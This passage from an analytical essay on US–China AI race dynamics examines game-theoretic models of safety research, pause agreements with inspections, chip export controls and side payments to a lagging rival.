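Safety research that cut the danger of each attempt from 25% to 16% would quadruple the overall risk. Even a cut to 6% would leave the world slightly worse off than before the research. Once both states are deploying their most capable version, further safety improvements lower the risk, but a research programme that stopped halfway would do harm.

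Risk compensation matters less when enmity is high. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements then start to pay off at a more dangerous stage of the technology, because hostile states are already taking risks that they would otherwise take only once the technology was safer. A leader's safety research is therefore less likely to backfire by encouraging risk-taking if Beijing and Washington are bitter rivals than if they are only moderately hostile.

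In Gan's model, halting and sharing safety progress each achieve little alone. If both countries continue until they finish, the risk is 94% when the leader halts for 12 months without sharing, and also 94% when it races but the follower adopts half of its safety progress. If the leader both halts and shares, the risk falls to 47%. But Gan's follower always races at full speed, so safer methods cannot make it go faster. A real follower that was holding back because its system was too dangerous might treat the shared methods as a reason to deploy it. The leader would therefore do best to share safety methods with a reckless follower, and to be more cautious about sharing them with one that is holding back.

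### Whether a lead helps to reach an agreement

A leader could also use its lead to bargain for restraint on both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they find it implausible that China is certain to do so, and they think American behaviour affects what China does. Whether chip denial would help with bargaining depends on whether an agreement is easier to reach when the US is far ahead or when the two countries are nearly level.

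Goldstein and Salib prefer the two rivals to be nearly level, as their footrace example suggests, especially when the rivals are countries that dislike gambling with their survival. They add that in a contest with momentum, each step forward is worth least when the two are tied, and the rival can match it. They point to New START, under which the United States and Russia verified cuts in their nuclear weapons, although its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

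That explains why countries might want a truce, but they also have to keep it. Gan models an agreement to pause in which either country could secretly resume. In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not find out in time, and falls back to 1.0 if it does. Suppose inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the rival has a response window of w months before it is too late. The chance of escaping detection for that long is exp(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

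1.0 + 2.2 × exp(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. Halving the response window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

The window also shrinks during the pause because chips keep accumulating, so a country that starts to cheat later can catch up faster. The table shows how long the agreement lasts when the follower starts six months behind. Its first column follows from Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power.

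| Leader's computing power for each unit the follower has | Response window at the start | Month in which the agreement stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| About 14 | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| About 6 | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.4 months | Cannot start |

This is a better argument for chip denial than most of its supporters make. In the second row, which is close to the actual ratio of 16, an agreement would last eight months. In the first row, it would last more than twice as long. If the two countries have equal computing power, deterring a follower that is six months behind takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the first row, and that much monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of inspections would make an agreement possible even with equal computing power. Gan's payoffs and costs are invented, so only the direction of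 these results applies to the real world.

A lead can also make the follower less willing to cooperate. The table assumes that if the agreement collapsed and both countries raced, each would end up with half of the control over the future. If the leader could expect 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. The agreement in the first row would then last 10.8 months instead of 18.9, and at 60% it would last only 2.9. Chip denial therefore gives China more reason to cheat, even as it gives the United States more time to react. It helps an agreement most if it slows a secret programme without making China expect to lose an open race, but it is hard to see how Washington could slow the programme without also worsening China's expected outcome in a race at least somewhat.

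The threat to resume racing must also be credible, but a leader that fears disaster enough to want an agreement may be too afraid to carry out the threat. Gan's main example assumes that governments see an open race as far less dangerous than it is in his own scenario. When he uses the scenario's risks, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that will probably end in catastrophe, so no amount of monitoring deters the rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4.

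The leader could instead offer the laggard a share of the technology for staying out of the race, on condition that the leader finishes safely. An extension of Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the size of the share needed. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 and no deal, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so its expected payoff is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.1. If the leader took every precaution, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6, for an expected payoff of almost 0.6. Losing to a perfectly safe leader is worth only 0.2 to the laggard, so the leader has to offer it 0.4 of the prize. Both then get 0.6, and the risk of disaster is zero.

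In general the leader must pay the laggard e − Δ, so a longer lead reduces the payment. But it also reduces what the leader gains from the deal. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pays 0.6 and is better off by 0.15. With a lead of 0.6, it pays only 0.2 but is better off by just 0.05, because it could already have been fairly safe without a deal.

The laggard must also trust the leader to keep its side of the deal after it has won, when nobody can force it to. Washington could deliver part of what it promises in advance, for example by giving China access to finished American models. It could also grant export licences for chips, which it can offer only because it now withholds them. But chips delivered in advance would help China rejoin the race if the deal broke down, so they would have to go to data centres that inspectors could monitor.
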